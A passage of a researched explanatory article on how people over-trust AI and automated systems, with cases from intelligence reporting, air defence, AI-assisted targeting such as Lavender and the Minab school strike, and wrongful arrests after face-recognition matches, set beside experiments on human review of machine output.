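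CNN's sources also mentioned similar earlier errors, according to The Maritime Executive's *Report: AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Without details of those errors or the number of AI-assisted reports that were sound, nobody outside the military can estimate how often such errors occur.

### Why the claim was believable

The false report fitted recent events. In late 2025, a US special operations team reportedly stopped a ship off Sri Lanka and confiscated Chinese-made parts bound for Iran that could make guided missiles more precise (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran*, 2025). In April 2026, US forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman. President Trump said it contained "a gift from China", which China denied (AFP, *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran*,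 2026). The false report may have come before or after that seizure. Either way, a commander had some reason to find another Chinese shipment plausible, and people tend to check a claim less carefully when they half expect it.

The United States had made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993, it accused China of letting a cargo ship, the *Yin He*, carry ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. In ADST's diplomatic oral history *Spy vs Spy* (2018), a former US official calls the evidence "by our standards fairly good intelligence". An inspection in Saudi Arabia ended that September and found no such chemicals on board.

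This supports an objection that 环球时报 attributes to social media users, who said the US military was blaming AI for its own weaknesses and pointed to the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. People can make this kind of mistake without AI, but the officials in 1993 had compared the evidence themselves and discussed whether someone was setting them up. They decided to question the Chinese foreign ministry first, and the dispute lasted for weeks before anyone searched the ship. In 2026, a chatbot compared the evidence, and the people planning the operation apparently did not know that until the last moment.

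### What fluent text does to analytic safeguards

Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current version dates from 2015, sets standards for analysis at US intelligence agencies. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain their conclusions are and consider alternative explanations. Colleagues or supervisors normally review an analysis before its release. It isn't publicly known which of these steps the ship report went through.

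Sourcing lets readers judge a claim by where it came from. An intercepted call from someone who packed the crates is better evidence than an anonymous post about the ship. A chatbot can merge the two into one sentence, so that the reader can't tell which information came from which source. The reader also can't tell whether the two sources are independent, which makes a large difference when the reader is looking for something rare.

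In an invented example, analysts screen 10,000 ships, ten of which carry weapons parts. Their tool flags nine of the ten, but also about 100 innocent ships, or 1% of them. A flagged ship has about an 8% chance of carrying weapons parts. If a second, independent source with the same accuracy also flags the ship, the chance rises to about 89%. If the second source is only repeating the first, the chance stays at about 8%. A summary that refers to "multiple sources" could describe either situation.

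Analysts are also supposed to state their uncertainty in standard terms. In the directive, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence in the underlying evidence is stated separately, so an analyst can call something likely while admitting that the evidence is thin. A chatbot can use the same terms when nobody has estimated a probability. Rewriting can also remove uncertainty. If a first answer describes cargo as "consistent with" nuclear components, a second request to put it into the usual format could produce a flat statement that the ship is carrying them. Nobody has reported whether this happened in the ship case, but the analyst used AI for both steps.

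Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, is meant to keep analysts from settling too soon on one explanation. They list several explanations, compare each with every piece of evidence, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. For the ship, the list might have included ordinary industrial equipment, a mistranslated manifest and military parts unrelated to nuclear weapons. A chatbot can produce such a list in seconds, but an analyst who starts with a single convincing answer may not ask for a list. If the chatbot has misread the manifest, every explanation it offers may also rest on that misreading.

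A reviewer with many reports to read can't reopen every source to catch what the analyst missed, and may judge partly by polish, which even a weak report can now have. Schuler writes that the ship report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An invented football match got into a British police report in a similar way. Reviewers also may not know that a report is AI-assisted. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the US military and intelligence agencies, which use different systems and safety procedures.

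These weaknesses are avoidable. A tool that links each claim to the original intercept or document could make sourcing easier to check than it was before AI, though only for readers with clearance to see the original.

### Few experiments with working analysts

Hardly any published experiments measure how often working intelligence analysts accept wrong AI output. The best-known study of the subject, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Alan Turing Institute, 2024), instead examined how analysts should present intelligence produced with AI's help to senior decision-makers. Two British intelligence bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, commissioned it.

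The Turing researchers spent seven months gathering evidence from staff in intelligence agencies and other parts of government. They concluded that AI was valuable for handling large amounts of data, and that agencies which failed to use it could weaken their own assessments. They also found that AI worsened familiar problems of bias and uncertainty, and that its limitations were hard for analysts to evaluate and explain. They recommended more training and a formal system for approving AI tools. Their findings are useful evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they don't include a rate of over-reliance to compare with those from medicine.

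Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) tested one of these safeguards, analysis of competing hypotheses, without AI. They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task with a known answer. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The safeguards may therefore have worked poorly even before analysts used AI.

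The medical experiments are the nearest substitute, but intelligence differs from medicine in ways that probably make over-reliance harder to correct. Analysts seldom learn the true answer, so they get few chances to discover where a tool is weak. Their subjects may also deceive them, as when a shipping company falsifies a manifest. But analysts learn to expect deception, which might make them more sceptical of a chatbot than the doctors were.

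An agency could measure this by applying the answer-first design to old cases whose outcomes it knows. Analysts would write reports with the help of AI summaries, and reviewers who did not know which summaries were wrong would decide which reports to release. The agency could then count how many errors got past the analysts, and how many of those also got past the reviewers and would have reached a commander.

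### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Military organisations have dealt with false computer warnings before. On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet missile strike appeared on screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and at other US command centres. The missiles came from a simulation, often described as a training tape, that had entered the live warning system by mistake. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. NORAD officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations that would have detected a real attack, found that none had, and judged the warning false within about six minutes.

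Stanislav Petrov was on duty on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet satellite warning system showed one US missile launch and then four more. He told the BBC in 2013 that the system gave the alert its highest reliability rating, and that protocol required him to base his decision on the computer. But the operators of other detection equipment told him they had registered no missiles. He also expected a real US attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. He reported a malfunction within minutes, although he later put the odds that the alert was real at about even. He was sure it was false only after 23 minutes, when no missiles had landed. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

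In both cases, people could compare the warning with evidence that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. The NORAD officers could do this because engineers had built separate sensors and crews at distant stations could report what each one showed. If a chatbot combines its sources before anyone sees them, an analyst can't make that comparison without going back to the originals. Confidence ratings can also mislead, as when Petrov's computer gave its highest rating to reflected sunlight.

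Petrov had reason to doubt the warning because five missiles made no sense as the start of a nuclear war. In contrast, a Chinese ship with weapons parts for Iran was just what some US officials expected to find. Reports that match expectations need stronger routine checks, because errors in them are less likely to make anyone suspicious.

NORAD and Petrov had only minutes, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A cargo ship's voyage takes days or weeks, so the US military could probably have followed this one while someone reread the intercepts. The ship may have been close to a port where the military could no longer have boarded it, but no public account mentions such a deadline. If there was none, the hurry came from the people planning the operation.

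These two cases are famous because people caught the false warnings, so they can't show how often that happens. Neither involved AI that writes persuasive text, and much of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own recollections years later. In 1979, officers caught the error by following a procedure that others could repeat, whereas in 1983 the outcome depended heavily on who was on duty. Nobody has said publicly whether a required review or one curious official exposed the chatbot's mistake in the Chinese ship incident. If it was a required review, the military has a later check that works, though it came dangerously late. If it was one official's curiosity, a different official might have let the boarding go ahead.

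## Targeting: fast approval of machine-listed targets

The false report about the Chinese ship concerned one target, and officials reread it before anyone boarded. An air campaign can involve hundreds of targets a day, many of them suggested by software, and US policy still requires a person to select each one. That approval makes someone answerable for the strike, but it prevents a mistake only if the person has time to check the target and can see some evidence that it is wrong.

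### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the soldiers believed it was attacking them. In April, Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Patriot was an older kind of automation than today's AI tools, but its crews also had to decide quickly whether to trust a computer's classification.

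According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, Patriot batteries were operating in automatic mode when the Tornado was hit. In that mode, the system fires at a threat unless a person stops it. Much of the software came from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere, where almost everything on the radar would be hostile. The software was still biased towards firing, and neither the crews nor Army leaders understood this.

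Over Iraq, almost everything on the radar was friendly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack. At that ratio, a large share of even a very accurate system's warnings can be false. If a system detected all nine attacks but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would also raise about four false alarms, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong.

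Accounts differ on how much the crews decided. Brookings says the crew that shot down the Tornado acted on the computer's recommendation, whereas Breaking Defense says the system fired automatically. After that shootdown, the Army left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When a faulty reading showed an incoming missile, Breaking Defense reports, an officer ordered the launchers brought "to ready", meaning that crews should prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired at the F/A-18. Brookings instead cites a 2019 study in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", but in both accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown, human control added nothing to the computer's judgement.

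John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the shootdowns, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He argued that more automation requires more expertise, because operators need to understand the system well enough to know when to intervene. But training was only part of the problem. The battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment, and the electronic signal that should have identified the jet as friendly failed. A better-trained crew might have trusted the computer less, but it would still have had little other information.

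The Army now requires crews to engage aircraft manually, but its manual says that they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The safeguard therefore depends on the computer classifying the target correctly, which it failed to do in 2003. A friendly jet that the system mistook for an anti-radiation missile could still be engaged automatically.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

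In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an AI system that reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to use Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data for each person. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and having "zero added-value as a human".

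At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that each target was male would remove some of them, but it would not catch other errors the officers described, such as listing a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

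A defender of the short check could argue that looking longer at the same data would not have raised accuracy above 90%. If so, the important decision came earlier, when the army accepted an error rate of one in ten, and the officers who approved individual names were mostly carrying out that decision.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military's and the officers' accounts conflict less about what the rules required than about whether people followed them in wartime. They directly contradict each other on what Lavender was for, and no public records would settle that question.

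### Random advice about whether to kill

People may give up even an independent opinion when a machine disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone task. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer.

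When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. In one experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the other, participants trusted the most humanlike version of the robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

Following random advice can only make a person with some skill less accurate. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time and gives way in two-thirds of disagreements with a coin toss will be right only 57% of the time.

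The participants were not military personnel deciding on real strikes, and the task was deliberately hard. They had only their memory of a briefly shown image to rely on, and no feedback that could have shown them the advice was worthless. A targeting officer can reopen the imagery or call a colleague. The experiment is good evidence that people easily abandon a weak judgement, but it can't be used to estimate how often trained officers with better evidence and more time would abandon theirs.

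### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in a report published in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) adds that the missiles hit a short time apart, and that the second killed many children who had gone upstairs after the first. The US government rejected the report. If the mission is right that the building was the intended target, the missiles worked properly and the mistake was made before launch.

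There is no final death toll. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. AP reports this as the total, but Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) reports it as the number of children and adds 14 adults, which would make 182. An early US report, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, put the toll at 175.

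The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, next to a naval base. Satellite images show that it had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The US target database, MIDB, still listed the site as military. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. A government watchdog warned about the system's shortcomings in 2020, but the automated replacement is years late.

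The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 recorded it in a tool with no link to MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times but did not update the entry. This may be partly because Iran's navy was not a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database. The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had focused on Iran's missiles and on other countries.

Palantir's Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can use it to identify a target, choose weapons and order an attack. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (Ardent, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry. In that account, Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first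 day, and it cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long reviewers had for each target, because many people work at once and planners prepare lists in advance. A hundred reviewers dividing the list among them could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in ten hours. No public account gives the time anyone spent on the school.

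Several people normally handle a target before an attack. Defense One describes a process in which intelligence staff compile possible targets and a separate list of sites, such as schools, that the military must not strike. A specialist then matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and other staff turn the list into a plan and orders. Most of these people rely on the original identification, so several approvals of the same database entry protect against a mistake much less than they seem to. For example, a lawyer who is wrongly told that a building is a Revolutionary Guard facility can apply the law correctly and still not catch the error.

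Two other checks might have introduced new evidence. One is target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. The other is a review by civilian-harm specialists, who did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team of such specialists had by then shrunk from ten people to one. The programme behind these teams had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

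Cohen reports that senior officers bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that sources attributed this to "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform. They did not identify the building as a school, but they gave commanders a reason to recheck the target. If this account is correct, automation bias describes only part of the error, because the officers who too readily accepted a computer-generated target also too readily dismissed a computer-generated warning.

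### Reported findings and inferences

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 26 November. The investigating officer sent a report to Central Command in April, and Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. The public knows of the inquiry's findings only through anonymous officials, and some common claims about the strike do not come from the inquiry.

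| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | UN mission, weapons specialists, remarks by Central Command's commander | Strong evidence, but no formal US acceptance of responsibility |
| The target database was out of date | Officials speaking to several news organisations | Consistent accounts, but no published record |
| Maven recommended the site and some staff trusted it too much | People involved in the inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg | Reported finding, without details of what those staff did |
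| Commanders bypassed warnings | Anonymous sources speaking to CNN | Press report, which CNN does not present as a finding of the inquiry |
| A person made the final decision | US policy, Bloomberg's description, and the opinion of retired general David Petraeus | Likely, but nobody has named the person or described the decision |
| A slower review would have spared the school | Reasoning from the other claims | Inference |

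The evidence for the last claim is mixed. Signs of a school were visible in commercial satellite images, and commanders reportedly ignored the warnings because they were in a hurry. But earlier reviewers, who presumably had more time, also failed to correct the entry. The age of the imagery may not have been the main problem either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019, and Erfan describes a 2018 image that already showed a football pitch and playground markings. If the military's images were equally clear, a reviewer could have found the school in them, but extra time would have helped only if the reviewer used it to question the label and look for signs of civilian use.

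Speed was also less necessary than in the Patriot cases. A Patriot crew that waits may die if the missile is real, whereas the school building had been in the same place for years. Commanders had a military reason to hit many targets at once, before Iranian forces could move or recover, but this does not explain why nobody checked the fixed sites before the campaign began.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". This is compatible with Bloomberg's later report of over-reliance on AI, because people had left the wrong entry in the database long before Maven included it in a list that staff approved quickly. A conventional planning team could have made the same mistake, but a team under less pressure to finish in minutes might have caught it.

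The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps operators use Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets directly. The New York Times also reported that it does not directly create targets, but Air Force Times reports that it ranked them by strategic importance. Ranking could have affected which sites people considered first, but there is no public evidence that Claude ranked the school.

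The 60% accuracy rate that critics often quote for Maven is how often it correctly identified tanks, compared with 84% for soldiers. Bloomberg published the figure in February 2024, two years before the strikes on Iran, and it does not apply to them. Identifying tanks is also a different skill from the one that failed at Minab, where the wrong label came from a database.

No one outside the military can calculate an error rate for the campaign, either. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, all described as legitimate, but journalists found destroyed civilian buildings. One well-documented mistake shows that the rate was above zero. The rate might have been very low, or there might have been other errors that drew less attention because fewer people died.

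### What changed by September

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the main intelligence database, so a wrong entry may remain there even after Maven flags it.

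These changes would probably have helped at Minab, because the evidence that the building was a school existed outside the target database. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with services such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. The comparison would be largely independent of the military's records, much as NORAD's radar stations were independent of the faulty warning display in 1979. A second AI that rereads the same database entry would add very little, even if a different company built it.

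Public information can also be wrong. Maps may be out of date, and an enemy could label a barracks as a clinic to protect it. A reviewer who treated every civilian label as decisive would reject some legitimate targets, so a person still has to weigh the conflicting evidence.

That takes time, which commanders were reportedly unwilling to spend in February. In an invented example, a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 that are wrong. The new checker flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 sound targets. Investigating all 114 flags at half an hour each would take 57 hours of staff work. If staff do this well, four wrong targets remain on the list, but all 20 remain if a commander overrides the flags to keep to the schedule.

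The four that the checker missed are also a problem, because they now appear to have passed an extra test. In the Nottingham mammography study, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI failed to flag when they used it than when they worked without it. Nobody has published a similar test of targeting staff, but the same could happen if reviewers spend less time on unflagged targets.

Before Bloomberg described the inquiry, witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was less about who decides than about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

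The military was slow to do this after the Minab strike. It normally follows a notable strike with a three-stage damage assessment, whose last stage combines all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reports that Central Command had not ordered that stage by early July, and had restricted access to interviews with the people involved while commanders were still attacking Iran. A US official replied that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the final assessment. The changes to Maven suggest that some lessons reached the people who run it. To find out whether the changes work, the military would have to count the wrong targets that the new version catches and misses, and the valid targets it flags by mistake. It would then have to compare reviewers' decisions with and without the new version.

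## Policing: face matches, false alerts and unsanctioned use

A targeting officer who doubts a building's label can check a satellite image, but a detective who doubts a face match may not settle the doubt by looking at the two faces again, because people are bad at telling whether two photographs of strangers show the same person. The evidence that would clear an innocent suspect usually comes from other sources, such as a bank statement or a home address 300 miles away. In the known wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States, police often failed to look for that evidence or disregarded it.

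### How a face search works

The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the process. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, filed it on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested in August 2024.

An operator uploads a picture of the unknown person, called a probe image, which often comes from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of photographs in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns a list of candidates, usually ranked by similarity. A person decides whether any of them could be the suspect, and detectives then investigate.

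The similarity score measures how close two templates are. It is easy to misread a score of 93% as a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person.

Face recognition software ranks faces by resemblance, so it can rank them correctly and still return no true match. If the culprit isn't in the database, the top candidate is the innocent person who looks most like the culprit. Large databases make a close lookalike more likely. Florida's system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If each stranger's photograph had a one-in-a-million chance of closely resembling the probe image, a search would find about 38 such photographs. A larger database is also more likely to contain the culprit, but the operator can't tell from the list whether it does.

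The examiner's choice from the list of candidates can matter more than the ranking. The Michigan State Police had a list of 243 candidates in the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in January 2020. The examiner chose Williams, who ranked ninth, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026).

### Why a lineup can repeat the error

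Police often test a face match by showing a witness a photo lineup, which places the software's candidate among "fillers", people known to be innocent. The witness's choice does not independently confirm the match, because the software selected the candidate for looking like the culprit. The police choose fillers who look like the candidate, so the fillers usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does. An honest witness with a good memory may therefore pick a candidate who is innocent.

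In an invented example, witnesses pick the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if a fingerprint led the police to that suspect, but 50% of the time if a face search did, because it found a lookalike. Suppose the police put the chance of guilt at 50% before the lineup. If the witness picks the suspect, that chance rises to 86% for the fingerprint suspect but only 55% for the face-search suspect. A detective who treats both results as equally strong will be far too confident that the face-search suspect is guilty.

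In more than half of the wrongful arrests known to the ACLU, a witness picked the software's false match from a photo lineup. In others, a police officer compared the pictures and also wrongly agreed with the software.

### How well people compare faces

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known experiment on candidate lists. The researchers used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport images. For each target face, participants saw eight candidates and decided which, if any, showed the same person. Half of the lists contained a true match, which was an older photograph of the target.

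| Group | Number | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff used this software every workday, checking 60 lists on average, but did no better than the untrained group. Years in the job made no difference either, probably because staff seldom learn whether they were right. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so choosing staff by a face-matching test might help more than choosing them by experience. The examiners did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they missed true matches about as often as everyone else.

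The examiners had more training, but White and colleagues could not tell whether training caused their advantage. People who are naturally good at the task may be more likely to become examiners and stay in the job. With only seven examiners, the size of the advantage is also uncertain.

These errors may come from misjudging the faces rather than over-relying on the software. White and colleagues showed the candidates in random order, so participants could not simply defer to the software's first choice. An officer who compares the faces and wrongly accepts a false match makes a commission error, but telling that officer to trust the software less would not make the faces easier to distinguish.

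More accurate face-matching software can make the examiner's job harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* cites a study by Clothier and colleagues in which newer, more accurate algorithms produced lists with more convincing lookalikes. Examiners then found fewer true matches and wrongly picked more innocent people. In another study it cites, which included Australian government face examiners and compared lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches.

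Raising the similarity score needed for a match has a similar drawback. It removes the less convincing false matches, but people find the remaining ones harder to reject, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). Depending on the threshold, reviewers in that experiment accepted between 8.5% and 21% of false matches. They recognised only 67% of true ones. A higher threshold can still be worthwhile. If it cut the number of false matches from 1,000 to 100 and raised the share that reviewers accepted from 8.5% to 21%, they would accept 21 false matches instead of 85.

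Police images are often much worse than passport photographs. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) tested people on very low-resolution faces. With ten pixels between the eyes, their accuracy was 50.7%, about the same as guessing, but their average confidence was 77%. With five pixels, accuracy fell to 35.9%, while confidence fell only to 70.7%. An officer's certainty about a blurry picture is therefore very weak evidence that the identification is correct.

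### What scores and case details do to judgement

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested whether a high score sways people. They recruited 149 US adults online and showed them a real suspect's photograph beside three presumably innocent lookalikes. The researchers randomly assigned the lookalikes scores of 98, 90 and 84 and attributed the scores to a fictitious program.

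Participants rated whichever face had the highest score as most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But the scores did not affect whom they identified, since those who chose a face picked the three candidates almost equally often. The greater danger was that people identified anyone at all as the culprit, as about three-quarters of them did.

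Personal details had more influence on the final choice. In a second task, the researchers randomly assigned biographies to the candidates, saying that one had committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time, and a third had served in the US Coast Guard. Participants most often identified the supposed repeat offender. A detective who sees a criminal record next to a face match may therefore think two pieces of evidence agree, when the record has changed how the face looks to them.

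The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and only 14% made fewer than two errors on an attention check. Stewart and Kukucka also cite an experiment in which researchers shuffled the ranked results of real database searches and gave them to working fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, which suggests that rankings can influence professionals too.

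A human check may also make the final decision less accurate than the software's own. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants compared pairs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system. They did better with it than without it, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors even on pairs that people normally found easy.

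### The known wrongful arrests

In June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false face match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The count is a minimum, and the people the ACLU has named do not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit over the face match go ahead, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

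Other organisations count differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. Most of the people known to be affected are Black, and studies have found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, and younger and older people.

Yu and Wessler, who both work for the ACLU, describe checks that police skipped or evidence they ignored. Much of the detail comes from the arrested people and their lawyers, who have an interest in making the investigations look careless, but many of the facts are easy to verify.

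| Check | Case and year of arrest | What police missed or disregarded |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | She lived in Oklahoma, and her social media posts placed her there at the time of the Maryland bank frauds |
| Location | Randal Quran Reid, 2022 | He had never been to Louisiana, where the crime took place |
| Physical description | Michael Oliver, 2019 | His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
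| Physical description | Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Physical description | Trevis Williams, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Forensic evidence | Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
| Witness statements | Robert Dillon, 2024 | A restaurant employee called the suspect a "regular", but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away |
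| Other leads | Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Police did not investigate the name on a fraudulent cheque |

Most of these checks don't require any skill at comparing faces. An officer can ask where a person lives or look at their arms. Because this information comes from outside the face search, it can show that a match is wrong in a way that a second look at the photograph cannot.

In Dillon's case, police reportedly checked a database of licence-plate readings, which showed no sign of his vehicles near the restaurant in the days around the crime. He alleges that the officer left this out of the warrant application. If so, the officer had contrary evidence and discounted it, which the Delft researchers would call strong automation bias. The officer could also have left it out deliberately to get the warrant, which would be worse than automation bias.

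Police rules already discouraged relying on a match alone. The Jacksonville Beach department's written policy described results as "strictly investigative leads", and Florence had a similar rule. But Dillon's lawyers say the Jacksonville Beach policy did not specify what evidence an officer needed before asking for a warrant or how to judge the quality of a probe image. An officer could believe that a witness's choice from a lineup satisfied the policy. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a face match and a photo lineup.

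### From a fake ID to jail in North Dakota

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, made several of these mistakes in the case of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee. They were looking for a woman who had used a fake ID in a series of bank thefts in the area in 2025.

Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran the face search while investigating a similar case. An investigator put the photograph on the fake ID through the department's own AI system, which returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo at Fargo's request. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures, as MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports.

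A criminal can put anyone's photograph on a fake ID. Even if the software was right that the photo showed Lipps, that would not have shown that she was the woman in the bank. The detectives needed to compare her with the surveillance footage. According to her complaint, which ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarises, the woman in the footage had a different build, facial features and tattoos.

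A Fargo detective nevertheless requested a warrant, and the state's attorney's office reviewed the case. In July 2025, officers arrested Lipps outside her home in Tennessee while she was babysitting. She spent several months in jail there, partly because of alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, before officers took her to North Dakota. She could not pay a $100,000 bond.

Lipps arrived at the county jail on 30 October, but Fargo police said they did not learn this until 5 December, according to Prairie Public (2026). Her lawyer told them about her alibi a week later. Bank records put her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Police interviewed her on 19 December, the charges ended on 23 December, and she left jail the next day. By then she had lost her home and her car.

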